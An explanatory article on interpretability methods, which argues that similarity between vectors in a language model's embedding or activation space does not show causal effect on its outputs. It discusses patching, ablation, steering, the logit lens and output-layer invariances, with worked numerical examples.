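# When similarity in embedding space misleads about causal effect on a model's output

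## Static similarity and causal effect

A language model turns each piece of text into a vector, a list of numbers that is hundreds long in small models and tens of thousands long in large ones. It alters this vector layer by layer and computes a prediction for the next word from the result. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies which internal parts of a model produce which behaviour, often judge whether two words or two learned features are related by comparing their vectors, usually by the angle between them. The angle alone does not show whether changing one vector would affect the output in the same way as changing the other, though a small angle may suggest that it would. The effect depends on everything the model computes between the vector and the output, which the angle does not measure.

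### From token to probability

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a capable model continues with "Rome".

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which need not be whole words: Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four of them for "Colosseum", according to *PatchLens* (2026). For each token the model looks up an embedding, a vector that represents the token. In the largest GPT-2 model, OpenAI's language model of 2019, the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens and each embedding has 1,600 numbers. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at that token's position. Every layer then adds to it twice. An attention block brings in information from earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network, processes each position separately. In the notation of McGrath,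 Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*,

zₗ = zₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

where zₗ is the stream after layer l, aₗ the attention output and mₗ the MLP output. Since layers only add, the stream at the end is the sum of the original embedding and every layer's contribution. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their analysis of transformers on this additive structure.

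The prediction comes from the last position, that of "in". The model normalizes the final stream, in many models by dividing it by the root mean square of its coordinates and multiplying each coordinate by a learned gain. It then takes the dot product of the result with the unembedding vector uᵢ of every token i in the vocabulary. Each dot product is a score, the token's logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

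logitᵢ = uᵢ · norm(z_final)  and  pᵢ = exp(logitᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(logitⱼ)

A token therefore has two roles, and many models use a separate vector for each, an embedding when the token occurs in the input and an unembedding vector when it is a candidate for the output. Elhage and colleagues point out that the best a transformer with no layers can do is approximate how often one token follows another, so the embedding of "Barack" should score highly against the unembedding vector of "Obama". Even in this model, there is no reason for a token to map back to itself.

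### Static measures and readouts

The dot product of two vectors a and b multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products. Cosine similarity divides out the lengths:

a · b = Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ  and  cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity runs from −1 for opposite directions through 0 for perpendicular ones to 1 for the same direction. It ignores the vectors' lengths, which can have a large effect on the model's output. Suppose the normalized final state is (2, 1) and two tokens have the unembedding vectors (1, 0) and (2, 0). Their cosine similarity is 1, but their logits are 2 and 4, so softmax gives the second token about 7.4 times the probability of the first.

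Comparisons of this kind are static measures, meaning they use fixed vectors or weights and never run the model on an input. "Rome" and "Paris" would plausibly score as similar in any model trained on ordinary text because they appear in similar sentences, but the model has to distinguish them to complete "The Colosseum is in" correctly.

A readout does run the model. It tries to recover information from a hidden state and leaves the state as it was. One common readout is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states. Another is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 in the blog post *interpreting GPT*. The lens takes the stream at an intermediate layer and applies the model's own last steps to it:

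lens(zₗ) = softmax(W_U norm(zₗ))

where W_U is the matrix of all unembedding vectors. Applied to GPT-2, it produced guesses that grew more sensible with depth. The post's explanation is that each layer adds to its input, so a model tends to keep the same coordinates from layer to layer. Nothing forces it to. A model could rotate the stream at every layer, undo the rotation later and compute exactly the same function, and the lens would return nonsense. Belrose and colleagues, in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), did find that the lens failed to give plausible predictions for some models, among them BLOOM and GPT Neo. They trained a correction for each layer. The more recent Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, makes a similar correction with an average Jacobian, the matrix that says how small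 changes in a state change the output.

Information can also be present without showing up in the lens. nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text in which "when people say plasma" occurs twice. The model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word ranked first in the lens only in the very last layers. To copy the word, the model must have carried some trace of it all the way through.

The logit lens gives a full set of output probabilities for a hypothetical case, though they are easy to mistake for an experimental result. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes them as the model's prediction "assuming nothing more is added to the residual stream", but in the actual run the later layers add a great deal. Suppose the lens shows "Italy" as the top token at a middle layer for the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Later layers may use that part of the state to arrive at "Rome", or it may be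 a by-product that they don't use. The readout is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires changing the state and letting the model finish.

### Interventions on one prompt

Interventions make that change. Three forms recur in the literature, and all of them work on the Colosseum prompt.

Ablation removes a component's contribution. A researcher who suspects that the MLP in some middle layer supplies the fact about Rome can replace its output with zeros and see whether the model still prefers "Rome". Because a component may never output anything close to zero, many researchers substitute its average output over a dataset instead. Either replacement can remove more than the fact about Rome. The MLP's output may also reflect that the sentence is English, that it is about a place, and that the place is the Colosseum, and losing any of these could affect the answer.

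Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, the values of its internal vectors on that input. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace one MLP's output with that MLP's saved output from the first run. If the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the saved output carried information about the landmark. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the choice of the first prompt determines what the experiment can find. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would instead find components that carry information about the prompt's language.

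The direction of copying also matters. Copying Louvre activations into the Colosseum run tests whether the original activations were necessary for "Rome", while copying Colosseum activations into the Louvre run tests whether they are sufficient to produce it. Replacing one component in the Colosseum run has no effect if a second component can supply the fact alone, and restoring one component in the Louvre run has no effect if both are required.

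Steering adds a vector v to the activation z in the stream, giving z + αv, where α sets the strength. To push the prompt "The Colosseum is in" towards Paris, a researcher could average the activations on many prompts about Parisian landmarks, subtract the average for Roman ones, and add the difference while the model processes the prompt. A large enough push in any direction may disrupt a model, so a change in the answer does not by itself show that this direction is special. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) therefore counts an effect as specific only if matched random interventions fail to reproduce it.

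All three need a measure of how far the output moved, usually the logit difference, which here is logit(Rome) − logit(Paris). A component that only promotes city names raises both logits, so its effect cancels out. Logit differences also add up roughly across components, unlike probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The choice of measure can change a finding. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Zhang and Nanda patched MLPs in GPT-2 XL during factual recall, and the last token of the subject looked much more important by probability than by logit difference.

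The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distribution before the intervention, P, with the one after it, Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ P(i) ln(P(i) / Q(i))

It is zero when P and Q are identical, and swapping them generally changes its value. Invented numbers for a vocabulary of three cities show how the two measures differ.

| | Rome | Paris | Florence | Logit difference, Rome − Paris | KL from the original |
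|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.08 | 0 |
| Intervention A | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | −2.08 | 1.46 |
| Intervention B | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 2.08 | 0.45 |

Intervention B changes the model's top answer to Florence, but the logit difference between Rome and Paris does not show this change. KL divergence does, but it would show an irrelevant change just as readily. The logit difference can also mislead when a patch only damages the model. Such a patch pulls all logits closer together, which looks like progress for "Rome" in a run where "Paris" was ahead. The individual logits are therefore worth checking.

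### Direct and total effect

An intervention on an early layer can affect the output in two ways. The residual stream carries the altered vector to the unembedding, and the altered vector also changes what later layers compute. The total effect is the change in the output when all later layers run on the altered input. The direct effect is the change when all later layers keep their outputs from the original run.

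Static similarity and causal effect can differ even in a residual network with two layers. Suppose the stream has two coordinates and there is no normalization. The output is the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris", which equals the first coordinate of the final stream, or its dot product with u = (1, 0).

- The stream starts at (1, 0).
- Layer 1 adds (1, 2), which makes (2, 2).
- Layer 2 multiplies the second coordinate by 1.5 and adds the result to the first. It contributes (3, 0), and the stream ends at (5, 2). The output is 5.

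Now we ablate layer 1 by replacing its contribution with zeros. Layer 2 receives (1, 0) and adds nothing because the second coordinate is zero, so the output falls to 1. The total effect is −4. For the direct effect, we again remove layer 1's contribution but hold layer 2's at its original (3, 0). The stream ends at (4, 0), so the output is 4 and the direct effect is −1. The other −3 is the indirect effect, which passes through layer 2.

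The dot product of layer 1's contribution with u is also 1, the size of the direct effect. The two match because the final stream is a sum. Removing one term while holding the others fixed changes each logit by exactly that term's dot product with the logit's unembedding vector. McGrath and colleagues prove the same for real transformers, provided the scale factor in the final normalization stays at its original value. Researchers call this method direct logit attribution, and *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes it as an extension of the logit lens to single components. The dot product therefore measures the direct effect, but it misses the effect of 3 that passed through the second coordinate, which is at a right angle to u.

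Suppose layer 2 instead adds whatever is needed to bring the first coordinate up to 5. Without ablation, it receives 2 and adds 3, so every vector is the same as before. With layer 1 ablated, it receives 1 and adds 4, so the output stays at 5. The direct effect is still −1, but the total effect is now zero. Without ablation, the two networks have identical activations on this input, and therefore identical cosines and dot products, but ablating layer 1 lowers the output by 4 in the first network and leaves it unchanged in the second. Real models behave somewhat like the second network, since later layers often make up part of what an ablation removes.

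### Why researchers compare vectors

One reason to use static similarity is that it takes less compute than intervening on the model. One matrix multiplication gives the cosine similarities between thousands of vectors, while an intervention takes at least one new run of the model for each component and prompt. Static similarity also needs no prompts. The angle between two fixed vectors is the same for every input, but a patching result holds for the prompts the researcher chose and may not carry over to others.

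The linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions, also gives a theoretical reason to treat similarity as meaningful. Its best-known evidence comes from word embeddings of the early 2010s, in which the difference between "king" and "queen" roughly matched the difference between "man" and "woman". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) state the idea for neural networks in general. Each feature, or property of the input, has its own direction, and the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. They expect this because networks consist mostly of linear operations, which can easily pick out a direction. If they are right, a small angle between two directions should reflect some relation between their features.

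Whether a model represents a concept as a direction depends on the concept. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. Several results contradict the strong version. For example, some models represent the days of the week on a circle. The weak version has plenty of support, but evidence that one feature is a direction in one model doesn't show that the same is true of other features or models. Even word analogies are less reliable than early tests suggested. GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, reportedly solved 75% of the problems in those tests but fewer than 30% on a larger benchmark.

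The survey also describes a causal version, due to Park and colleagues, that consists of three claims about a concept such as grammatical gender. The static claim is that the differences between paired words share a direction, the readout claim is that a linear probe can measure the concept, and the intervention claim is that adding a vector can change it. Park and colleagues showed that one suitably chosen inner product relates the three claims, but their proof covers only the last layer, immediately before the unembedding.

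To find feature directions inside a model, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Models seem to represent more features than the stream has dimensions, by giving them directions that are almost but not quite perpendicular, and an SAE tries to separate them again. Its encoder turns an activation vector a(x) into a long list of non-negative numbers hⱼ(x), most of them zero on any one input. Its decoder then rebuilds the vector from fixed directions dⱼ and a constant b, as in the definition from Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*:

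a(x) ≈ Σⱼ hⱼ(x) dⱼ + b

Each SAE feature has a fixed direction and an activation that depends on the input. The cosine between two decoder directions is computed directly from the SAE's weights. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* that this cosine doesn't show whether the two features are active on the same tokens, whether one changes the other, or whether their relation depends on what was already in the residual stream.

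*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) compares a geometric ranking of SAE features with the effects of ablating them. The researchers ranked features in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct by the dot product of their decoder directions with the direction of a truthfulness probe. They also ranked them by the gradient of the model's True/False logit difference, which measures how strongly the difference responds to a small change in each feature. The two top-16 lists shared two features. The researchers then ablated features by subtracting their contributions hⱼ(x)dⱼ from the stream. Ablating sixteen features that ranked high on both measures flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements, compared with 6% for sixteen that ranked high only on the probe measure and 1% for sixteen random features. Ablating the probe-only features changed the probe's output the most, but it changed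 fewer answers than ablating the features that ranked high on both. The gap between these two groups narrowed to 12% against 8.5% when the researchers built the rankings on one half of the statements and ablated on the other, and the test covers only one probe in one model under instructions to deceive. Ablating probe-only features always flipped more answers than ablating random ones, so alignment with the probe did carry causal information, but it was a poor guide to which features affected the answers most.

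## The output layer: what the mathematics fixes and leaves free

Two language models can give every token the same probability in every context even though the angles between token vectors in one differ completely from those in the other. This is possible even at the output layer, where angles should be most likely to predict effects because only a dot product and a softmax separate the vectors from the prediction. Below, s is the normalized final state and uᵢ is the output vector for token i, so the token's logit is uᵢ · s.

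### Shifting every token vector

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding one vector c to every unembedding vector raises every logit by the same amount, c · s, and the common factor cancels:

exp((uᵢ + c) · s) / Σⱼ exp((uⱼ + c) · s) = exp(uᵢ · s) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ · s)

If a vocabulary has two tokens with unembedding vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), their cosine similarity is 0. Adding (10, 10) to both gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), which have a cosine similarity of 220/221, or about 0.995. Adding (−0.5, −0.5) to the original vectors instead makes them opposites, with a cosine similarity of −1. The predictions are identical in all three cases because softmax uses only the difference between the two vectors, which is always (1, −1).

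The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave the correct token, so adding the same vector to every output vector doesn't change it. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) uses this by subtracting the average output vector from every output vector after each training step. This keeps the logits small without changing the probabilities, loss or gradients.

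Without such a correction, the optimizer determines where the average ends up. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) shows that the gradients for all output vectors sum to zero at every step, so plain stochastic gradient descent leaves the average where it started. Adam, the most widely used optimizer for language models, scales each token's step separately and gives rare tokens relatively larger steps, so the average drifts away from the origin. The paper compares standard Adam with a variant that scales all tokens' steps equally, using GPT-2-style models with 760 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. The test loss was 2.68 with standard Adam and 2.65 with the variant, while the length of the average vector was 1.21 and 0.03, respectively. Cosines between word vectors had a correlation of only 0.03 with benchmark ratings of word similarity under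 standard Adam, against 0.58 under the variant. The two models therefore predict text almost equally well but differ greatly in how well their cosines reflect word meaning. The models were trained separately, though, so their vectors may differ by more than a shift.

Some training choices restrict the shift. Weight decay penalizes the squared lengths of weights, and the total squared length of the unembedding vectors is smallest when they are shifted so that their average is zero. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's algorithm applies no weight decay to these vectors. Some developers add a z-loss, a penalty that keeps the logarithm of the softmax denominator close to zero. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) points out that centering the output vectors preserves the cross-entropy but changes the z-loss. Many models use weight tying, where each token has a single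 vector for input and output, so shifting the vectors would also change what the first layer receives.

### Changing the coordinates

A model can also multiply every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix M, provided that it undoes the change in the final state:

(M uᵢ) · ((M⁻¹)ᵀ s) = uᵢ · s

The logits themselves are now unchanged, as are their differences. In the simplest case, M multiplies one coordinate of the unembedding vectors by a number, and the model divides the same coordinate of the state by that number. The table shows this for the second coordinate of two token vectors.

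| Factor | Token vectors | Final state | Logits | Cosine of the token vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (2, 1) | 3 and 1 | 0 |
| 10 | (1, 10) and (1, −10) | (2, 0.1) | 3 and 1 | −0.98 |
| 0.1 | (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) | (2, 10) | 3 and 1 | 0.98 |

If the model's states and token vectors are varied enough, shifts and matrices of this kind account for all the freedom at the output layer. *All or None* (2024) proves that two next-token predictors with the same output distribution are then related by an invertible linear map. The result requires the two distributions to be exactly equal. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs pairs of models with a small KL divergence between their outputs whose representations are not linearly related, by swapping clusters of states together with the matching unembedding vectors. Theorems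 of this type cover only the last vectors before the softmax, which is why *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) considers no others.

A real transformer can't use every matrix M. Root-mean-square normalization gives all final states the same length before it applies the learned gain. If the states point in enough different directions, only rotations and reflections preserve all these lengths, and they don't change cosines. But the gain still allows the rescaling in the table in any model of this design, because doubling the gain on one coordinate and halving that coordinate in every unembedding vector changes no logit. Weight decay on both sets of weights would favour some scalings over others. A researcher can remove the ambiguity by multiplying the gain into the unembedding vectors before comparing them.

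*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) turns this into a general test. If two settings of the weights compute the same function but give different values for some quantity, that quantity is not a property of the function. Rotations and uniform scaling preserve cosines, but other invertible matrices do not. All invertible matrices preserve both the number of independent directions in a set of vectors and the dot product between a state and a difference of unembedding vectors. Direct logit attribution, which measures direct effects on logit differences, is therefore unaffected by either freedom.

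The test has practical consequences in attention, where a softmax acts on dot products between query and key vectors. Multiplying the queries by an invertible matrix and undoing this in the keys leaves those dot products unchanged, but it can change the cosines between keys. KeyDiff, a method for saving memory, uses these cosines to decide which stored keys to discard. As Yao and colleagues note, it could therefore discard different tokens in two models that compute the same function. They don't dispute that the method works well in practice.

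Yao and colleagues accept the objection that researchers study one particular trained model, and that its cosines are facts about that model even if other weights would have given different ones. They add that drawing a wider conclusion from those cosines requires first showing that they are stable across random seeds and training runs.

### Cosines that depend on the regularizer

The best-known warning about cosine similarity concerns the same rescaling in a much simpler model. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied matrix factorization, which recommender systems use to predict what a user will like. The data matrix X has a row for each user and a column for each item. The model approximates X by XABᵀ, where each row of B is the embedding of an item. It learns A and B by minimizing one of two objectives, in which ‖·‖²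 is the sum of a matrix's squared entries and λ sets the strength of the regularization:

1. ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²
2. ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

Objective 1 depends on A and B only through their product. For any invertible diagonal matrix D, replacing A by AD and B by BD⁻¹ leaves the product unchanged, so the predictions and loss also stay the same. But the item embeddings change, because D⁻¹ can rescale their coordinates by different amounts. Scaling each embedding to unit length doesn't generally undo this.

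The extreme case is a model with as many dimensions as items. The singular value decomposition writes the data as X = UΣVᵀ, where V is an orthogonal matrix and Σ holds the singular values σᵢ. One solution of objective 1 is A = B = VS^½, where S is diagonal with entries 1/(1 + λ/σᵢ²). Choosing D = S^½ turns B into V, whose rows are perpendicular unit vectors, so the cosine between any two different items is zero. Choosing D = S^(−½) turns B into VS, whose rows are generally not perpendicular. Both choices give the same loss on the same data, so neither is favoured over the other.

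Objective 2 penalizes the two sets of embeddings separately, as weight decay does in deep learning, so rescaling them changes the loss. Its solution is unique up to rotations, which don't affect cosines. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these unique cosines are the best measure of similarity. Practitioners can't simply prefer objective 2, because objective 1 is equivalent to training with randomly deleted inputs, and earlier experiments found that it predicts held-out data better.

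The researchers also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters and fitted models with 50 dimensions. Under objective 1, three reasonable choices of D left the predictions unchanged but gave very different item similarities. Objective 2 gave another pattern of similarities.

These results hold for linear models. Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, because different layers may have different regularization, but they don't test this. The rescaling of the gain shows that a transformer's output layer has the same diagonal freedom, but not how much cosines vary in trained models.

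Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the training is at fault, not the cosine. If embeddings must stay at unit length during training, a rescaling would generally break that constraint, so the optimizer can't choose an arbitrary D. Normalizing the vectors only after training doesn't prevent that choice. The reply is right about models trained on cosines, such as many image and sentence encoders, but Bouhsine overlooks an exception in the proof. The unit vectors (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) have a cosine of 0. Multiplying their first coordinates by 1.22 and their second by 0.71 gives (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which still have unit length but a cosine of 0.5. A large and varied set of embeddings would rule out such a rescaling. A language model that computes its logits as plain dot products has no unit-length constraint on its unembedding vectors, and Bouhsine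 concedes that the warning applies to such models.

### The causal inner product

Another response is to replace the ordinary dot product with one that suits the model. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, choose one based on which concepts can vary independently. They call gender and the choice between English and French causally separable because all four combinations exist: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". A change from English to French and a change from English to Russian are not causally separable, because a word can't undergo both. They define a causal inner product as any inner product that makes the directions of causally separable concepts perpendicular.

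Finding one directly would require the directions of thousands of concepts. The researchers instead assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept is uncorrelated with its value on any causally separable concept. Knowing that a random word is French, for instance, says little about whether it refers to a woman. From this they derive a family of inner products with one free number per dimension. They have no principle for choosing these numbers and set them all to 1, which gives

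⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(u)⁻¹ b

where a and b are differences between unembedding vectors and Cov(u) is the covariance matrix of all the unembedding vectors in the vocabulary, each counted equally. Using this product amounts to whitening the vectors, that is, rescaling the space until the vocabulary varies equally in all directions, and then taking ordinary dot products.

The product solves the problem of arbitrary coordinates. A shift affects neither the covariance nor the differences. An invertible matrix M turns Cov(u) into M Cov(u) Mᵀ, and the M's cancel:

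(Ma)ᵀ (M Cov(u) Mᵀ)⁻¹ (Mb) = aᵀ Cov(u)⁻¹ b

All models with the same predictions and vocabulary therefore give the same result, provided their states vary enough for the identifiability theorem to apply.

The researchers tested the inner product on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts, each defined by pairs of single-token words. Under it, most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, while related ones, such as different verb forms, were not. They also intervened on the model by adding Cov(u)⁻¹a to the final state, where a is a concept's direction in the space of unembedding vectors. With the male-to-female direction and the prompt "Long live the", "queen" became the top token at a strength of 0.2, and "king" had left the top five by 0.4. Across a set of similar prompts, the intervention raised the logit of "queen" relative to "king" but left that of "King" relative to "king"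 unchanged.

The ordinary dot product did fairly well on LLaMA-2 too. It gave most separable concepts low similarity, but it wrongly related the difference between common and rare words to many other concepts. On Gemma-2B it failed to capture the relations between concepts, while the causal inner product still worked. Gemma-2B ties its input and output vectors, which Park, Choe and Veitch suggest as a possible reason. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation for the partial success on LLaMA-2 in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*. They prove for a simplified part of the training problem that gradient descent tends to align a concept's direction among states with its direction among token vectors, although the loss doesn't require this. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between the two sets of directions was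 at least 0.97. The alignment in LLaMA-2 was much weaker, so training gives some reason to use the ordinary dot product but doesn't guarantee that it works.

Later work builds on the causal inner product. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to place states and token vectors in one space. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025), sparse autoencoders trained on an unwhitened unembedding matrix produced features with no coherent meaning, though the researchers judged this by reading examples.

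The main criticism of whitening is that it makes almost everything look perpendicular. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, applied it to words for emotions. Words for joy clustered around zero along a sadness direction, where one would expect negative values. Made-up categories that mixed words such as "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus" gave the same result, and so did a random, untrained unembedding matrix. High dimension explains much of this. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is about 0.016 for the 4,096 dimensions of LLaMA-2. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all its token vectors exactly perpendicular, regardless of what the model had learned.

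Golechha and colleagues mostly test a follow-up paper on hierarchies of concepts, but their argument also weakens the evidence from LLaMA-2. Concepts would be nearly perpendicular by chance, so finding that they are hardly confirms that the inner product is the right one. The criticism doesn't explain why related concepts stood out, and it doesn't affect the intervention results. Golechha and colleagues also object that the method requires concepts that a pair of single tokens can express, which excludes truthfulness and sycophancy.

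### A metric from the probabilities

The causal inner product is the same for every context, whereas the effect of a change at the output depends on what the model was about to predict. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, therefore measure the distance between two states by the KL divergence between their output distributions. Let L(s) = ln Σⱼ exp(uⱼ · s), the logarithm of the softmax denominator. For two states s and s′,

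KL(P_s‖P_s′) = L(s′) − L(s) − ∇L(s) · (s′ − s)

The right-hand side is how far L at s′ lies above its tangent plane at s. Mathematicians call this gap a Bregman divergence when L is convex, as it is here. The gradient ∇L(s) is the expected unembedding vector, the average of all token vectors weighted by their current probabilities. The second derivative is the covariance of the token vectors under the same weights, written Cov_s(u). For a small change δ in the state,

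KL ≈ ½ δᵀ Cov_s(u) δ = ½ Var_s(u · δ)

The quantity uᵢ · δ is the change in the logit of token i. The divergence is therefore half the variance of the logit changes, with likely tokens weighted most heavily. If the logits of all likely tokens change by the same amount, the prediction hardly changes, however long δ is. Neither a shift nor a change of coordinates affects this variance.

With two tokens, a step that changes their logit difference by ε gives a KL divergence of about ½p(1 − p)ε², where p is the probability of one of them. For ε = 0.1:

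| p before the step | p(1 − p) | KL divergence | p after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.00125 | 0.525 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.00005 | 0.991 |

The same vector has about 25 times less effect on the output when the model is already 99% certain, even though its length and its angles to both token vectors are unchanged. No fixed similarity between vectors can reflect this, because the effect also depends on the model's state before the vector is added.

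Averaging two states does not average their predictions. Suppose one context gives "Paris" a probability of 0.89, "Berlin" 0.01 and "the" 0.10, and another context swaps the probabilities of the two cities. Averaging the predictions gives 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. Averaging the states averages the logits, which gives about 0.33, 0.33 and 0.35, so "the" becomes the top token although it was not the top token in either context. Park, Nief and colleagues observed the same pattern in real models. An image model favoured a picture of a black-and-white dog halfway between the states for "a black dog" and "a white dog".

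### Why a probe is not a steering vector

A linear probe w reads a concept from a state s through the dot product w · s. Many researchers then add w to s to strengthen the concept. This mixes two kinds of vector, because when the coordinates change, a probe must change in the same way as the unembedding vectors to keep its reading, while states change in the opposite way.

In the first row of the earlier table of rescaled coordinates, the probe (0, 1) reads 1 from the state (2, 1). Adding the probe to the state gives (2, 2) and raises the logit difference between the tokens from 2 to 4. In the row with factor 10, the equivalent probe (0, 10) also reads 1 from its state, (2, 0.1), but adding it raises the logit difference from 2 to 202. With factor 0.1, the difference rises only to 2.02. The three models make the same predictions and their probes give the same readings, but the seemingly identical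 intervention changes the logit difference by very different amounts. Steering vectors obtained by subtracting one average state from another don't have this mismatch, though model behaviour may not determine them uniquely either.

Park, Nief and colleagues propose dual steering, which adds the probe to the expected unembedding vector, a vector of the same kind. In practice, the method takes small steps δ in the state that solve

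Cov_s(u) δ = εw

and recomputes the covariance after each step. The earlier intervention with Cov(u)⁻¹a has the same form, but uses one covariance for all contexts and counts every token in the vocabulary equally. The researchers prove that, of all states with a given probe reading, dual steering finds the one whose output distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the original, if such a state exists. Under further assumptions, it also disturbs unrelated tokens as little as possible. After "He is my", for example, steering from male to female should move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave "friend" alone.

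The equation often has no solution. When a model puts nearly all its probability on "father" or "uncle", the weighted covariance contains almost no variation in the direction of "mother". The researchers therefore add a small constant, 0.005, to the diagonal of the matrix. Adding the constant first pushes the model towards less certain predictions, where the steering direction becomes available. To save computation, they include only the 20,000 most likely of Gemma-3-4B's roughly 262,000 tokens.

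The tests of dual steering on Gemma-3-4B used final-layer states from 10,000 web texts and more than 300 word pairs, for concepts such as verb forms and English versus French. Other tests used MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions with images. Both ordinary and dual steering continued until the target concept reached a probability of 0.9999 relative to its counterpart. The comparison used three measures of side effects: the total probability of the relevant pairs, the KL divergence of everything unrelated to the concept, and changes in the ranking of unrelated outputs. In the main comparisons, one on Gemma and two on MetaCLIP-2, dual steering did better on all three measures along the whole path to the target.

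After text ending "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", steering towards third-person verbs should change "maintain" to "maintains". Ordinary steering shifted much of the probability to "to" along the way, while dual steering moved it directly between the verb forms. When steering the caption "a photo of one cat" from cat to dog, the ordinary method gave a picture of both animals as the top result at intermediate strengths. Dual steering went from pictures of cats to the corresponding pictures of dogs.

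The advantage depends on the steering direction. Ordinary steering often preserved unrelated probabilities nearly as well when the researchers used the difference between average states, a vector that belongs in the space of states. The theorem also assumes that all states with the same probe reading give the concept the same probability, but the researchers' measurements show that this is only approximately true.

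These results also bear on how to measure an intervention. Park, Choe and Veitch judged theirs by logit differences, a choice they criticize in the later paper. The logit differences among "king", "queen" and "King" can be exactly as intended while probability moves to unrelated words, as it did to Florence in the earlier example with three cities. Measuring the whole distribution at the output layer requires only the unembedding matrix and the current state. For a vector in an earlier layer, it also requires the Jacobian of all the later layers.

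## Hidden layers: theory and perturbation tests

Two small changes of equal length to the same hidden state of GPT-2 small can differ more than a million-fold in how far they move its predictions. Each later layer transforms these changes, so lengths and angles measured at one layer may be quite different by the last.

Let δ be a small change in the residual stream at the last token position. The next layer passes δ on through the stream and adds its own response. To first order, this response is some matrix B₁ times the change, so the layer turns δ into (I + B₁)δ, where I is the identity matrix. The Jacobian of all n later layers is the product of such factors:

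J = (I + Bₙ) ⋯ (I + B₂)(I + B₁)

The final normalization contributes one more factor. If every B were zero, the later layers would not respond to the change, and only the direct effect would remain. For a change at an earlier token position, the Jacobian must also include the attention that carries the change to later positions.

Like any matrix, J amounts to a rotation, then a stretching or shrinking along perpendicular axes, then another rotation (either rotation may include a reflection). The rotations preserve angles, so any change in angle comes from uneven stretching. In the two invented cases below, the output is two logit differences.

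| Rows of J | Two vectors | Their cosine | Their effects | Cosine of the effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (0, 0.1) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) | 0.995 |
| (0.01, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) | 0.98 | (0.01, 0.1) and (0.01, −0.1) | −0.98 |

The perpendicular vectors in the upper row have almost the same effect on the output because J maps both mainly to the first logit difference. The vectors in the lower row share a large component that has almost no effect on the output, but differ in a small component that accounts for nearly all of their effect.

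If the output of interest is a single number, such as one logit difference, J reduces to a gradient g and the effect of δ is the dot product g · δ. The length of δ then doesn't indicate the sign of the effect. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) therefore separates the two quantities. A large difference between two hidden states may favour the correct answer, a competitor or neither.

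### The Jacobian metric

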